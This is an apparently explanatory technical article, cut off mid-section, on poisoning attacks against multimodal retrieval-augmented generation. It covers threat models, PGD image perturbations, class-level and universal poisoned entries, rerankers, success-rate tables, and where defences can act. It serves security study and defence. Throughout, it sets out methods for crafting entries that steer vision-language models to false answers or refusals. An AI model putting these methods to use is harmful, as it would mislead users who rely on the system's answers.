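# Poisoning attacks on multimodal retrieval-augmented generation, and defences at query time and in training

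## How multimodal retrieval works and what a poisoned entry must do

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions in two stages. A program first searches a store of documents for material close to the question, and a generative model then writes an answer from the question and that material. In multimodal RAG, the stored documents, the question or both include images. For example, a user might photograph a church and ask for its name and age. The system finds captioned pictures that resemble the photograph and passes them to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. *Ask in Any Modality* (Abootorabi, Zobeiri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than a hundred papers on multimodal RAG, gives two reasons why developers use the method: a model's training data goes out of date, and models invent facts.

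Many systems fill the store from Wikipedia, news sites or other sources open to outsiders. In a poisoning attack, someone adds an item designed to change the system's answers, without altering the model. The item has to lie closer to the question than genuine material does, so the attack depends on how the search measures closeness.

### From query to answer

The store is usually called the knowledge base, and each entry in it here pairs one image with one text. Before any query arrives, the system converts every entry into an embedding, a vector of typically several hundred numbers whose direction represents the entry's content. Systems commonly do this with a pair of CLIP-type encoders, one network for images and one for text. Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP (contrastive language-image pretraining) in 2021. They trained the two networks together on captioned pictures so that a picture's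 vector would be similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other captions. A program can therefore compare a sentence directly with a photograph.

When a query comes in, the same encoders turn it into a vector. The system scores each entry by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the entry's vector and the query's, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It keeps the k highest-scoring entries, often three or five. The encoders and this search together make up the retriever. Some systems use the dot product instead, which also depends on the vectors' lengths. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and 7 defences, mostly on text systems, and found dot-product retrieval particularly vulnerable because it gives an attacker more room for optimisation.

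Some systems add a reranker after the retriever. In one arrangement, the retriever passes on a longer list of candidates, and a multimodal model evaluates whether each image and its caption are relevant to the question. The system keeps the candidates with the highest probability of a "yes".

The generator, a vision-language model, then writes the answer. Its input differs between systems. *DSPrompt* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which proposes defending a retriever with learned soft prompts (a few trained vectors inserted into a frozen model), gives the generator the query with its image and up to 300 characters of each retrieved caption, in rank order. The generator does not receive the images in the retrieved entries. In such a system, an entry's image affects only retrieval, so anything meant to mislead the generator must be in the text.

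### Image-only and fused retrieval

An entry with an image and a text has two vectors, and retrievers differ in what they do with them. An image-only retriever compares the query with the image vector and leaves the text for the later stages. A fused retriever combines the two into one. Liu and colleagues use a normalised sum,

$$\Phi(d)=\frac{v+t}{\lVert v+t\rVert},$$

where v is the entry's image vector, t its text vector, and the division brings the sum back to length 1. *UniIR* (2023), a system for queries and entries in any mix of image and text, uses a weighted sum under the name score-level fusion, and *Generalized Contrastive Learning for Universal Multimodal Retrieval* (2025) cites it as evidence that addition works for CLIP-type models. If the query also has an image and a text, the score breaks down into four comparisons: image with image, text with text, and the two crossed pairs.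 An attacker who alters only the entry's image directly changes two of them. *UniIR* includes another design as well, feature-level fusion, in which further network layers mix image and text features into a single vector. The simple arithmetic of sums does not carry over to it.

A two-dimensional example shows how an added entry takes over. Suppose the query is at 0 degrees and two genuine entries, A and B, are at 35 and 50 degrees. Their cosines with the query are 0.819 and 0.643, so a system that keeps only the top entry passes A to the generator. An attacker then adds an entry whose image vector is at 10 degrees and whose text vector is at 20, both of length 1. Their sum is (0.985 + 0.940, 0.174 + 0.342) = (1.925, 0.516), which has length 1.992. Dividing by that length gives (0.966, 0.259), a vector at 15 degrees.

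| Entry | Angle to query | Cosine | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine A | 35° | 0.819 | 1 | 2 |
| Genuine B | 50° | 0.643 | 2 | 3 |
| Poisoned | 15° | 0.966 | – | 1 |

After the injection a top-1 system answers from the poisoned entry alone. A top-2 system still has A in view and loses B.

An image-only retriever would score the same poisoned entry at cos 10° = 0.985 whatever its text, even if the text were on an unrelated subject and lay at 90 degrees to the query. In the fused retriever, that text would move the entry to 50 degrees, level with B and behind A, unless the attacker compensated by moving the image vector to the other side of the query. An attack on a fused retriever therefore has to account for both the image and the text.

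Fusion does not test whether an entry's image and text agree. Suppose the text vector lies 20 degrees from the query, on the opposite side from the image. The image and text are then 30 degrees apart instead of 10, yet their sum is only 5 degrees from the query and scores 0.996, higher than before. To find out whether the image and text belong together, a defender must run a separate consistency check, which usually measures the similarity of their two embeddings.

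### The attacker's position and the two conditions

In the threat model used here, the attacker can add entries to the knowledge base but cannot change the retriever, the generator or the users' queries. This excludes attacks that perturb the user's image, such as HV-Attack. In Liu and colleagues' version, the defender controls the whole system but doesn't know which entries are poisoned or which attack produced them. Some attackers want the system to give a particular false answer and others want it to refuse, either for chosen questions or whenever a trigger phrase appears.

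*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) says attackers could plant poisoned entries through Wikipedia edits, fake news, malicious websites, or an insider with access to a company's private collection. It cites an earlier, conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. The evidence on the attacks comes from experiments, and neither *PoisonedRAG* nor *DSPrompt* documents a real incident against a deployed multimodal system.

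The attack also depends on how much the attacker knows about the retriever. In the white-box setting the attacker has its weights, which is realistic for systems built on public models. Zou and colleagues give the example of ChatRTX, an NVIDIA framework whose default retriever anyone can download. In their black-box setting the attacker can neither inspect the retriever nor query it. The attacker may then optimise the poisoned entry against a surrogate, an open retriever used in place of the hidden one, and hope that the entry works on both.

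*PoisonedRAG* deals only with text, but later work takes its division of the attacker's task from it. Zou and colleagues treat the attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker chooses texts to add so that the language model, reading only the k texts the retriever returns, gives the attacker's answer to as many target questions as possible. Under the retrieval condition, a poisoned text must rank in the top k for its target question. Under the generation condition, the model must give the attacker's answer when that text is its only context. The two can conflict, since a copy of the question matches it as closely as possible but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore build each text from two parts, one for each condition.

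They tested this on 2023-generation language models, with Google's PaLM 2 as the default, and added five poisoned texts per question to a knowledge base of 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia. On 100 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the system gave the attacker's answer in 97% of cases, even in the black-box setting. Other attacks that met only one condition mostly failed. Storing the bare question as a text filled all five retrieved places with poison but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Texts that a jailbreaking method had optimised to force an answer were not retrieved, and succeeded in 2% of cases.

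Plain disinformation, which is false text on the subject with no part devoted to retrieval, did much better than either. It succeeded for 69% of the Natural Questions items and all of the items from HotpotQA, a second question set. False text about a subject is often close to questions about that subject anyway, so an attacker can sometimes meet the retrieval condition without designing the text for it.

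The 97% is also partly due to the number of poisoned texts. The system retrieved five texts and the attacker supplied five, so poison usually filled the entire context. A single poisoned entry has to prevail over the k − 1 genuine ones retrieved with it. *PoisonedEye* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addressed this harder case in vision-language systems by injecting one image-text pair, designed with one property for retrieval and one for generation. Liu and colleagues call these two requirements retrievability and inducibility. In their account, a perturbed image provides retrievability and malicious text provides inducibility.

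Not every multimodal system allows that split. *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025) attacks visual-document RAG, which retrieves from collections of document images. In this setting, one malicious image must both be retrieved and cause a misleading answer, so the paper's white-box attack optimises for several objectives at once.

Whether a poisoned entry is retrieved also depends on the genuine entries it competes with. When Zhang and colleagues added more correct texts to Natural Questions in their benchmark, the success rate of the black-box *PoisonedRAG* attack fell from 62% to 11%. (The starting figure is below the 97% reported by Zou and colleagues, who judged answers by matching strings, whereas the benchmark used GPT-4o-mini.) In the two-dimensional example, this is like adding genuine entries at 5 or 10 degrees, so that a poisoned entry at 15 degrees no longer ranks first. Adding correct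 texts is easy for popular subjects but helps little with obscure ones, about which few genuine entries exist.

### Moving an image's embedding

To bring an image closer to a query, the attacker starts from an ordinary picture and adds an adversarial perturbation, a small change to its pixels that moves the embedding in a chosen direction. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues described in 2017. With I₀ for the original picture, T for the entry's text and δ for the perturbation, one step for a fused retriever is

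$$\delta_{s+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta_s+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}\,\mathrm{sim}\big(\Phi(q),\Phi(I_0+\delta_s,T)\big)\Big),\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to increase the image's similarity to the query q. The method moves each value by a small step η in that direction. The projection Π then limits each value's total change from the original to at most ε. The method is called "descent" because increasing the similarity is equivalent to minimising its negative. For an image-only retriever, the formula omits the text T.

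Liu and colleagues use PGD to produce training examples for their defence, with ε set to 0.05, η to 0.005 and 20 steps. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε caps the change in each pixel at about 13 of the 255 brightness levels. Twenty steps in the same direction would add up to 0.10, twice the cap, so the projection limits the result.

A change of this size can carry a picture across the embedding space, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the encoder's high sensitivity to adversarial perturbations. Part of that sensitivity comes from the number of values in a picture, which is 150,528 for 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. The change in similarity is approximately the sum, over all these values, of the change in each value times the slope of the similarity at that value. PGD gives every change the same sign as its slope, so no term is negative and many tiny contributions add up. With random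 noise of the same size, positive and negative terms largely cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root (here about 388) of the number of terms. For example, if the slope were 0.0001 everywhere and each value changed by 0.05, the aligned total would be 0.75 and the random one about 0.002. A real encoder is not linear over such distances, so PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the slopes at each. Ordinary contrastive training also does little to constrain the encoder's response to pixel patterns that no camera produces, because it uses natural pictures and captions.

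An attacker can compute the gradient only with the retriever's weights or a similar enough surrogate model. In Zou and colleagues' text experiments, the black-box and white-box attacks both succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions with PaLM 2, because an attacker can write effective text without a gradient. For images, the gap between the two kinds of attack can be wide. *One Pic is All it Takes* found that visual-document systems were vulnerable to a single image meant to disrupt the answer to any query, but robust to the black-box version of that attack.

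### Measuring an attack

Two measures follow the two conditions. The poison retrieval rate, PRR@k, is the share of queries whose top k results contain at least one poisoned entry. The attack success rate, ASR, is the share for which the system gives the attacker's intended answer. For a set of test queries Q, with R_k(q) the top k entries for query q, P the set of poisoned entries, A(q) the system's answer and a_q the attacker's,

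$$\mathrm{PRR@}k=\frac{|\{q\in Q: R_k(q)\cap P\neq\varnothing\}|}{|Q|},\qquad \mathrm{ASR}=\frac{|\{q\in Q: A(q)=a_q\}|}{|Q|}.$$

A high PRR with a low ASR means that the retriever returned poisoned entries but the generator mostly did not follow them. ASR can also be high when PRR is low. If the attacker's aim is a refusal, every refusal the generator would have given anyway counts as a success, so experimenters need the clean system's refusal rate for comparison. PRR@k does not measure how many of the results are poisoned, so one poisoned entry among five counts the same as five.

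The equality in the ASR formula needs a rule for when two answers match. Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the system's reply, and they checked this rule against human judges. For GPT-4 in the black-box setting, the rule gave an ASR of 97% and the judges gave 92%. For Vicuna-7B, a small open model, in the white-box setting, the figures were 96% and 88%. A gap of a few points between two defences can therefore come from the scoring rule.

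Neither measure shows how much a defence harms ordinary use. A retriever that returned nothing would score zero on PRR, so a test of a defence must also measure how well the system answers when nobody attacks it.

### When a defence can act

The operator of a system can intervene when someone adds an entry, while the system answers a query, or in training before deployment.

Checks on new entries need to run only once per entry. The operator can restrict who may contribute, check entries for consistency or signs of manipulation, and add genuine material on subjects where there is little. However, the operator does not yet have the query, and an entry that looks harmless by itself may be aimed at a question nobody has asked yet.

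A query-time defence filters, reorders or cross-checks the entries that the retriever returns. It can compare a suspicious entry with the query and with its neighbours in the list, but the system must run that comparison at every query. Liu and colleagues object to the growing computation and add that such checks are often calibrated to fixed attack distributions, so they may not transfer to new ones. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, detectors made little difference to most attacks. Hybrid methods, which combined detection with changes to the prompt or the system, did better but still prevented only part of the damage.

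A training-time defence changes the weights of the retriever or the generator, or adds trained parameters to them. Most of the extra computation happens before deployment, although changing the retriever also means recomputing the embeddings for the whole knowledge base. The model may learn to resist little beyond the attacks in its training set. A demanding test is an adaptive attack, in which someone who knows the defence optimises poisoned entries against the defended system.

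## PoisonedEye and Poisoned-MRAG, attacks on systems queried with an image

When a user asks a system about a photograph, the attacker may never have seen that query. Between March and July 2025, three groups published attacks on systems queried with an image, and each described its attack as the first of its kind. All three attacks add image-text pairs to the knowledge base. They differ mainly in how much the attacker must know beforehand about the photograph, the question and the retriever.

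### One pair for one photograph

The task is simplest for an attacker who has both the photograph and the question. PoisonedEye, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, then requires only one added pair. The attacker starts from an ordinary picture I₀ and a text T that contains the desired answer, and perturbs the picture until the pair as a whole lies close to the query. Liu and colleagues, who used the attack in their own tests, give the retrieval part of its objective as

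$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \lVert \Phi(q)-\Phi(I_0+\delta,\,T)\rVert^2 ,$$

where Φ(q) is the query's embedding and δ the perturbation. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine. Minimising it is therefore the same as maximising cosine similarity, and PGD can do either. The text stays fixed while the pixels change.

The perturbed image and the false text have to be in the same entry. *Spa-VLM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the alternatives on a system that searches by image alone. Poisoning methods designed for text-only RAG had a success rate of 0%, because a false text without a closely matching picture never reached the results. Poisoned images without misleading text reached the results but left the answers unchanged. Adding malicious images and malicious texts as separate entries also failed, because the search can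 find the malicious image but the text stored with it is harmless.

Text-only poison fails completely here because the search uses only images. In a retriever that combines image and text, a text that closely matches the question can bring an entry somewhat closer to the query even if its image is unrelated.

### One pair for a whole class of photographs

Attackers can seldom predict which photograph a user will take, but they may know what it will show. Zhang and colleagues therefore extended PoisonedEye from one query to a class of queries, such as all photographs of one kind of place. The attacker collects auxiliary pictures of the class, computes their embeddings and uses the average as a stand-in for the unknown query. With u₁ to u_m for the embeddings of m auxiliary pictures, the objective can be written as

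$$c=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_i,\qquad \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(c,\ \Phi(I_0+\delta,\,T)\big).$$

The dot product with an average equals the average of the dot products, so moving the entry towards the centre c raises its mean similarity to all the auxiliary pictures.

A simplified calculation shows why the centre is such a good position. Suppose that any two pictures of the class have a cosine similarity of ρ. The squared length of c is then ρ + (1 − ρ)/m, and a new picture of the same class has, with the direction of c, a cosine of

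$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho+(1-\rho)/m}} .$$

For ρ = 0.6, the values are as follows.

| Auxiliary pictures | Cosine between a new picture and the centre |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 0.728 |
| 60 | 0.770 |
| Unlimited | 0.775 |

An entry placed at the centre would score about 0.77 for a photograph the attacker has never seen, while a genuine picture of the same class would typically score 0.60. Averaging removes details peculiar to each picture, such as the lighting or camera angle, and keeps what the class has in common. By the same calculation, a few dozen pictures are enough. However, if the store contains a genuine picture that closely resembles the user's, perhaps of the same building from the same side, that picture can score higher than 0.77 and outrank the poisoned entry.

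Liu and colleagues ran the class attack against an undefended system, using the same datasets, store and procedure as the original work. The store contained 2 million image-text pairs from OVEN-Wiki, a collection based on Wikipedia. Their main retriever was OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, an open CLIP-type model that its developers described in 2023. Their generators were LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B and Qwen-VL, for which they cite papers from 2024. Although the results are recent, the models are about two years old.

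For each class, the attack used 60 auxiliary pictures and changed each pixel value by at most one sixteenth of its range. The false answer was "I don't know". Liu and colleagues used a variant that Zhang and colleagues had designed to survive a defence that re-matches captions. This variant has an extra term that keeps image and text similar. The queries came from Places365, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and from ImageNet, which mostly sorts them by the object shown.

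| Queries | Poison ranked first | Poison in top 3 | Attacker's answer | Same answer as with a clean store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 82.30% | 88.05% | 81.15% | 17.70% |
| ImageNet | 71.40% | 88.84% | 62.67% | 39.84% |

The poisoned entry reached the top three about equally often on both datasets, but on ImageNet it ranked first less often and the generator gave the attacker's answer less often. This suggests that the generator tended to follow the top-ranked entry and was less affected by a poisoned entry ranked second or third.

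The two right-hand percentages for ImageNet add up to 102.51%. Under the matching rules, at least 2.5% of the answers must therefore have counted as both the attacker's and the clean system's, so small differences in these columns mean little. In another run on Places365, with ten queries for each of the 365 categories, Liu and colleagues got lower figures for the undefended system: 67% for first place, 77% for the top three and 66% for the attacker's answer. The class attack clearly works on these models, but its success rate varies by more than ten points between set-ups.

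Adding more poisoned pairs barely improved the attack. With ten injected pairs instead of one, the share of Places365 queries with a poisoned pair in the top three results rose from 88.05% to 88.66%, and the attack success rate from 81.15% to 82.77%. This is probably because all ten pairs are aimed at the same centre, so a photograph that is unusual for its class is far from all of them.

The choice of "I don't know" also makes the class attack easier, because one text has to work for every question about every picture in the class. A refusal fits all of those questions, whereas a specific falsehood, such as a wrong construction date, fits only some. The success rates in the table therefore measure how often an attacker can stop the system from answering, not how often one pair could make users believe something false about a whole class.

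### Clean-label and dirty-label entries

*Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) again assumes an attacker who targets a particular query. It uses the image to meet the retrieval condition from *PoisonedRAG* and the text to meet the generation condition. The attack has a clean-label version, in which the image and text still agree, and a dirty-label version, in which they do not.

The dirty-label version drops that restriction, so an attacker can attach the false text to a picture that already matches the query, even the target photograph, without perturbing it. Any encoder gives identical pictures the same vector, so in an image-only retriever the copied photograph scores 1, the highest possible value.

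In the clean-label version, the picture shows what its text describes. The name comes from research on poisoned training data, where a clean-label example has a correct label. Such a picture is usually not the closest one to the query, so the attacker perturbs its pixels to move its embedding closer to the query's. A person checking new entries would still see an ordinary picture with a fitting caption.

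The fused retriever described earlier adds four comparisons between the query and an entry. Suppose the cosine between any image and any text is 0.25, including between the image and text of the same query or entry. The fused similarity is then the sum of the image-image and text-text cosines plus 0.5, all divided by 2.5.

| Entry | Image with image | Text with text | Fused similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
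| Genuine | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Dirty-label, copied photograph | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Clean-label, before perturbation | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Clean-label, after perturbation | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

In this example, the clean-label entry scores lower than the genuine one until the attacker perturbs its image. It then scores almost as high as the copied photograph. To keep the image and text visibly consistent, the attacker has to compute this perturbation, which requires the retriever's weights or a good surrogate.

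Some false answers make the mismatch in a dirty-label entry easier to detect than others. If the text gives the wrong century for a church in the photograph, the image and text are still about the same church, and their embeddings may be quite similar. If the text describes a different object, a reader or a consistency check can detect the mismatch more easily. In a clean-label entry, the image and text appear to match to a person, but their embeddings may be less similar because the perturbation has moved the image's embedding away from the picture's visible content.

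*Poisoned-MRAG* tests its attack on two datasets from 2023. InfoSeek contains factual questions about the subject of a picture, and OVEN contains questions about which Wikipedia entity a picture shows. The experiments covered eight vision-language models, all released by March 2025, and compared the attack with five others. With five poisoned pairs for a target query in an InfoSeek store of 481,782 pairs, the attack success rate reached 98%, higher than that of the other methods. This was the best result among several combinations of model and attack version, so it is not typical of the models tested. The paper also reports that four defences gave only limited protection.

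Liu and colleagues later ran the clean-label attack on InfoSeek with their own set-up. They made five poisoned copies for each of 50 targets. They allowed changes of up to 16 of the 255 brightness levels, twice what they say many attacks use. They ran PGD for 300 steps, which raised the mean similarity between poisoned entry and query from 0.78 to 0.97. In one of their examples, a user asks who founded a building, and the correct answer is the Teutonic Order. The genuine entries score about 0.80 and the poisoned one about 0.97.

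Without a defence, poison ranked first for every query, but the system gave the attacker's answer for only 60%. Five copies with similarities near 0.97 probably filled most or all of the places in the results, so a lack of poisoned context is unlikely to explain the other 40%. The attack failed instead at the generation condition, and in 30% of cases the answer still matched the one the system gives with a clean store. The generator also receives the user's photograph and may recognise its subject without the retrieved texts.

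The 60% and 98% figures are not directly comparable. The 60% is for the clean-label version alone in a single set-up and, with 50 independent targets, has a sampling error margin of about ±14 percentage points.

Knowing the exact query gives an attacker a larger lead in similarity over genuine entries. In the class attack on Places365, poisoned entries had a mean similarity of 0.68 to the queries, compared with 0.67 for genuine entries. That was enough to rank first for most queries, because a nearest-neighbour search ranks entries by similarity, however small the lead. But a defence can remove such a small lead more easily than one of nearly 0.2.

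### Spa-VLM and systems with a reranker

The system that Yu and colleagues attacked has an extra stage, a reranker. The system first retrieves entries whose images resemble the user's photograph. The reranker then compares each entry's text with a combined embedding of the photograph and the question, and passes the best-matching texts to the generator. A poisoned entry therefore has to pass both comparisons to reach the generator. If its image resembled the photograph but its text was unrelated to the question, it would be retrieved and then rejected by the reranker.

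Like the class version of PoisonedEye, Spa-VLM assumes that the attacker knows what the user's photograph will show but does not have the photograph. The attacker gathers pictures of the same category to approximate the photograph's embedding, then makes the poisoned images by perturbing pictures from other categories so that their embeddings move towards that approximation. A vision-language model writes the false texts and repeatedly rewrites them so that they score well with the reranker and lead the generator to the attacker's chosen answer.

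The answers in Spa-VLM are specific to each question, unlike the refusal in Liu and colleagues' class tests. In one example, a user submits an image of a protected animal and asks whether it may be hunted and eaten, and the attacker wants the system to say yes. The attacker must therefore anticipate the question as well as the category, and add separate entries for each question.

Yu and colleagues injected five entries per question and report success rates above 80% on two datasets that draw on Wikipedia. The store for Encyclopedic-VQA had 2 million clean entries and the one for InfoSeek had 100,000. Because the stores belong to different datasets, the results do not isolate the effect of size. They do fit the way retrieval works, since a poisoned entry only has to outrank the genuine entries closest to the query, however many unrelated ones there are. That is also why five pairs among the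 481,782 in *Poisoned-MRAG*, about 0.001% of the store, could be enough. The models in Spa-VLM date from May 2025 or earlier.

Specific false answers can do more harm than refusals, because a user who would notice a refusal may not notice an error. In later work on medical systems, *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that their attack, M3Att, consistently made systems give clinically plausible but wrong answers in experiments with five language models.

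### What the attacker has to know

The attacks differ in what the attacker needs. In the table, "access to the retriever" means having its weights or a surrogate that behaves similarly enough.

| Attack | Knowledge of the query | Access to the retriever | Pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEye, single query | The photograph and the question | Yes | 1 |
| PoisonedEye, class | Sample pictures of the class | Yes | 1 |
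| Poisoned-MRAG, dirty-label | The photograph and the question | Not if the attacker copies the photograph | 5 |
| Poisoned-MRAG, clean-label | The photograph and the question | Yes | 5 |
| Spa-VLM | Sample pictures of the class, and the question | Yes, and to the reranker | 5 per question |

An attacker can realistically know the exact picture when many people share it, such as a news photograph, a company logo or a product picture from a shop's website. This is much less realistic for a photograph that a tourist takes in the street, so the attacker has to target its class and accept a weaker match.

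Access to the retriever matters most for attacks that perturb pixels. Yu and colleagues assume full access, partly because a fair security test should allow for a knowledgeable attacker. If an operator uses a private encoder or fine-tunes a public one, the attacker has to optimise the image on a surrogate model. A perturbation exploits how one particular network responds to patterns that are meaningless to people, and another network may respond differently.

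Liu and colleagues found undefended systems vulnerable with both OpenCLIP and SigLIP, a second CLIP-type model, so the weakness is not peculiar to OpenCLIP. They do not report a test in which they optimised a picture against one encoder and searched with the other, so their results do not show whether a single poisoned picture would work on both.

Hiding the retriever gives no such protection against a copied photograph, because its embedding matches that of the query's image in any encoder. The attacker still needs a text that the generator will follow, but *PoisonedRAG* obtained effective texts by prompting a language model, without the weights of the model it targeted. For systems that search images of documents, *One Pic is All it Takes* also used prompts to generative models in place of gradient optimisation when the attacker had no access to the system. The resistance to black-box attacks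 mentioned earlier therefore applies only to the universal version, not to attacks on chosen queries.

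## MM-PoisonRAG, entries aimed at one question or at every question

The attacks described so far target systems that search with a user's photograph. Many users only type a question, such as how many people a certain painting shows, and the system has to find the picture that answers it. Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on such systems in *MM-POISONRAG*. The retriever must compare text with images, and a weakness in this comparison can bring a single poisoned image to the top of the results for almost any question.

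### Text questions and the "Yes" reranker

A CLIP retriever compares the question's text embedding with the image embedding of every entry and returns the N closest entries. It does not use the captions, and in control runs, false captions attached to blank or irrelevant pictures never reached the generator. A vision-language model then reranks the candidates by how likely it is to answer "Yes" when prompted to judge whether each picture is relevant to the question. Finally, the generator reads the highest-scoring entries and writes the answer.

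Ha and colleagues used two sets of questions about pictures, MultimodalQA and WebQA. They kept only the questions that both of their vision-language models, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, got wrong without retrieval. This left 125 questions from MultimodalQA, so each one accounts for 0.8 percentage points, and 1,261 from WebQA. The knowledge base contained only the entries linked to the questions, so it was far smaller than the stores of 2 million pairs in the previous section. The models date from 2021 to 2024.

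The four attack settings differ in the attacker's aim and in the models whose weights the attacker has.

| Setting | Aim | Access to weights | Entries added |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPA-BB (localised, black-box) | A chosen false answer to one question | None | 1 per question |
| LPA-Rt (localised) | A chosen false answer to one question | Retriever | 1 per question |
| GPA-Rt (global) | Wrong answers to every question | Retriever | 5 in total |
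| GPA-RtRrGen (global) | Wrong answers to every question | Retriever, reranker and generator | 1 in total |

### One entry for one question

In the black-box version of the localised attack, a language model generates a wrong answer and a caption that supports it. An image generator then produces a matching picture. In one example, the question is how many characters appear in a painting called *Twelfth Night*. The correct answer is three, and the attacker adds a picture and a caption with five characters. The attacker needs the question in advance but does not perturb any pixels.

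The second version starts from the same generated picture I₀ and uses PGD to move it closer to the question q. With f_I and f_T for the retriever's image and text encoders, the objective is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \cos\big(f_I(I_0+\delta),\,f_T(q)\big).$$

The table gives the results on MultimodalQA with LLaVA as both reranker and generator. True recall is the share of genuine supporting entries that reach the generator, and poison recall is the same measure for poisoned entries. When a reranker is used, the retriever sends it five candidates and it keeps one.

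| Attack | Reranker sees | True recall | Poison recall | Correct answers | Attacker's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No reranker | 83.2% | – | 59.2% | – |
| None | Image | 66.4% | – | 51.2% | – |
| None | Image and caption | 81.6% | – | 56.8% | – |
| LPA-BB | No reranker | 53.6% | 36.0% | 41.6% | 22.4% |
| LPA-BB | Image | 40.8% | 43.2% | 33.6% | 36.8% |
| LPA-BB | Image and caption | 37.6% | 55.2% | 33.6% | 40.0% |
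| LPA-Rt | No reranker | 8.8% | 88.8% | 11.2% | 56.8% |
| LPA-Rt | Image | 28.0% | 60.8% | 23.2% | 47.2% |
| LPA-Rt | Image and caption | 23.2% | 74.4% | 19.2% | 48.8% |

Without a reranker, the perturbation raises poison recall from 36.0% to 88.8% and the share of attacker-chosen answers from 22.4% to 56.8%.

A reranker weakens the optimised attack, because the perturbation is tuned to CLIP and has no particular effect on the reranking model, but it strengthens the black-box attack. CLIP often ranks the unperturbed picture between second and fifth, where it would do no harm in a system that reads only the top entry. The reranker then moves it to first place, because both the picture and the caption closely match the user's question. When the reranker can read the caption, the two versions are close, at 40.0% and 48.8%. With Qwen-VL-Chat in both roles, the figures are 46.4% and 49.6%, a difference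 of four questions. Hiding the retriever's weights therefore gives a system with such a reranker little protection against an attacker who knows the question.

The black-box attack depends more than the optimised one on the quality of the generated captions and pictures. The main tests used GPT-4o for the captions and Stable Diffusion 3.5 for the pictures. The black-box attack's best result with LLaVA fell from 40.0% to 21.6% when the captions were generated by the much smaller Mistral-7B, and to 31.2% when the pictures came from DALL·E 3 at a low quality setting. The optimised attack still reached 45.6% with the Mistral captions and 55.2% with the DALL·E pictures.

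On WebQA, the system gave the attacker's answer to only about 15 to 23% of questions, even when poison recall was 99.8%. The generator reads two entries per question on WebQA, and Ha and colleagues suggest that a genuine entry beside the poisoned one lets the model recover. This can explain the black-box results, but not those of the optimised attack without a reranker. True recall there was 10.9%, and each question has two genuine entries, so at most 22% of questions can have had one in the context. A more likely explanation is that WebQA is hard for these models. The clean system with LLaVA answered only 26.0% of the questions correctly, and a generator that misreads genuine evidence may misread false evidence too.

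One poisoned entry can fill only one of the two places, so the low true recall probably means that poisoned entries aimed at other questions filled many of the remaining places. An image moved towards one text question can apparently end up close to many other questions.

### The gap between image and text embeddings

CLIP-type encoders place images and texts in largely separate regions of the same space. Contrastive training rewards a model for scoring the right caption above the wrong ones, which it can do even if all the images stay some distance from all the texts. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, measured this gap in ImageBind, which embeds images, text, audio and other kinds of data.

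| Pair | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Random image and random text | 0.014 |
| Two random texts | 0.219 |
| Two random images | 0.292 |
| Image and its own caption | 0.311 |
| Perturbed image and a text query | 0.392 |
| Centre of the text queries and a text query | 0.454 |

A picture and its own caption score only 0.311, barely more than two unrelated images. The texts point in similar enough directions that their centre scores 0.454 with an average query. The formula given earlier for the class version of PoisonedEye predicts 0.46 for a centre computed from 100 texts with a mutual similarity of 0.219. An attacker who perturbs a picture towards this centre does not reach it, but gets close enough to score 0.392. On average, the perturbed picture is therefore closer to a query than the picture the query describes, and the retriever ranks it first for most queries.

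The attacker lacks this advantage when the query is a photograph, because such queries lie in the same region as the stored images and genuine matches score much higher. Zhang and colleagues used bird photographs to search a collection of 200 others. With ImageBind, their perturbed picture ranked first for only 5.5% of queries but reached the top ten for 87.7%, so a system that passes many entries to its generator would still be exposed.

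### One entry for every question

The global attack of Ha and colleagues uses the gap directly. It starts from random noise and changes the pixels to maximise the summed cosine similarity between the image's embedding and those of all the questions in the task, which moves the image's embedding towards their centre. The result looks like noise, so a person reviewing new entries could easily reject it. The attacker adds a caption that says the entry is relevant to any question, so that the reranker will rank it highly. Five other captions of this kind worked about as well.

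An attacker with access only to the retriever adds five such entries. They cut true recall to 1.6% on MultimodalQA (two questions out of 125) and to 0.0% on WebQA. Reranking makes no difference, probably because the retriever passes on five candidates and the poisoned entries fill all five places. A longer candidate list might include genuine entries for the reranker to choose, but these experiments always used five candidates. The systems still answered 8.8% of MultimodalQA questions and 13 to 15% of WebQA questions correctly, evidently without help from the genuine entries.

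An attacker with the weights of all three models adds one entry and optimises its image I for every stage at once:

$$\max_I\ \sum_i\Big[\lambda_1\cos\big(f_I(I),f_T(q_i)\big)+\lambda_2\log P_{\mathrm{rr}}(\text{Yes}\mid q_i,I,T)+\lambda_3\log P_{\mathrm{gen}}(\text{refusal}\mid q_i,I,T,X_i)\Big].$$

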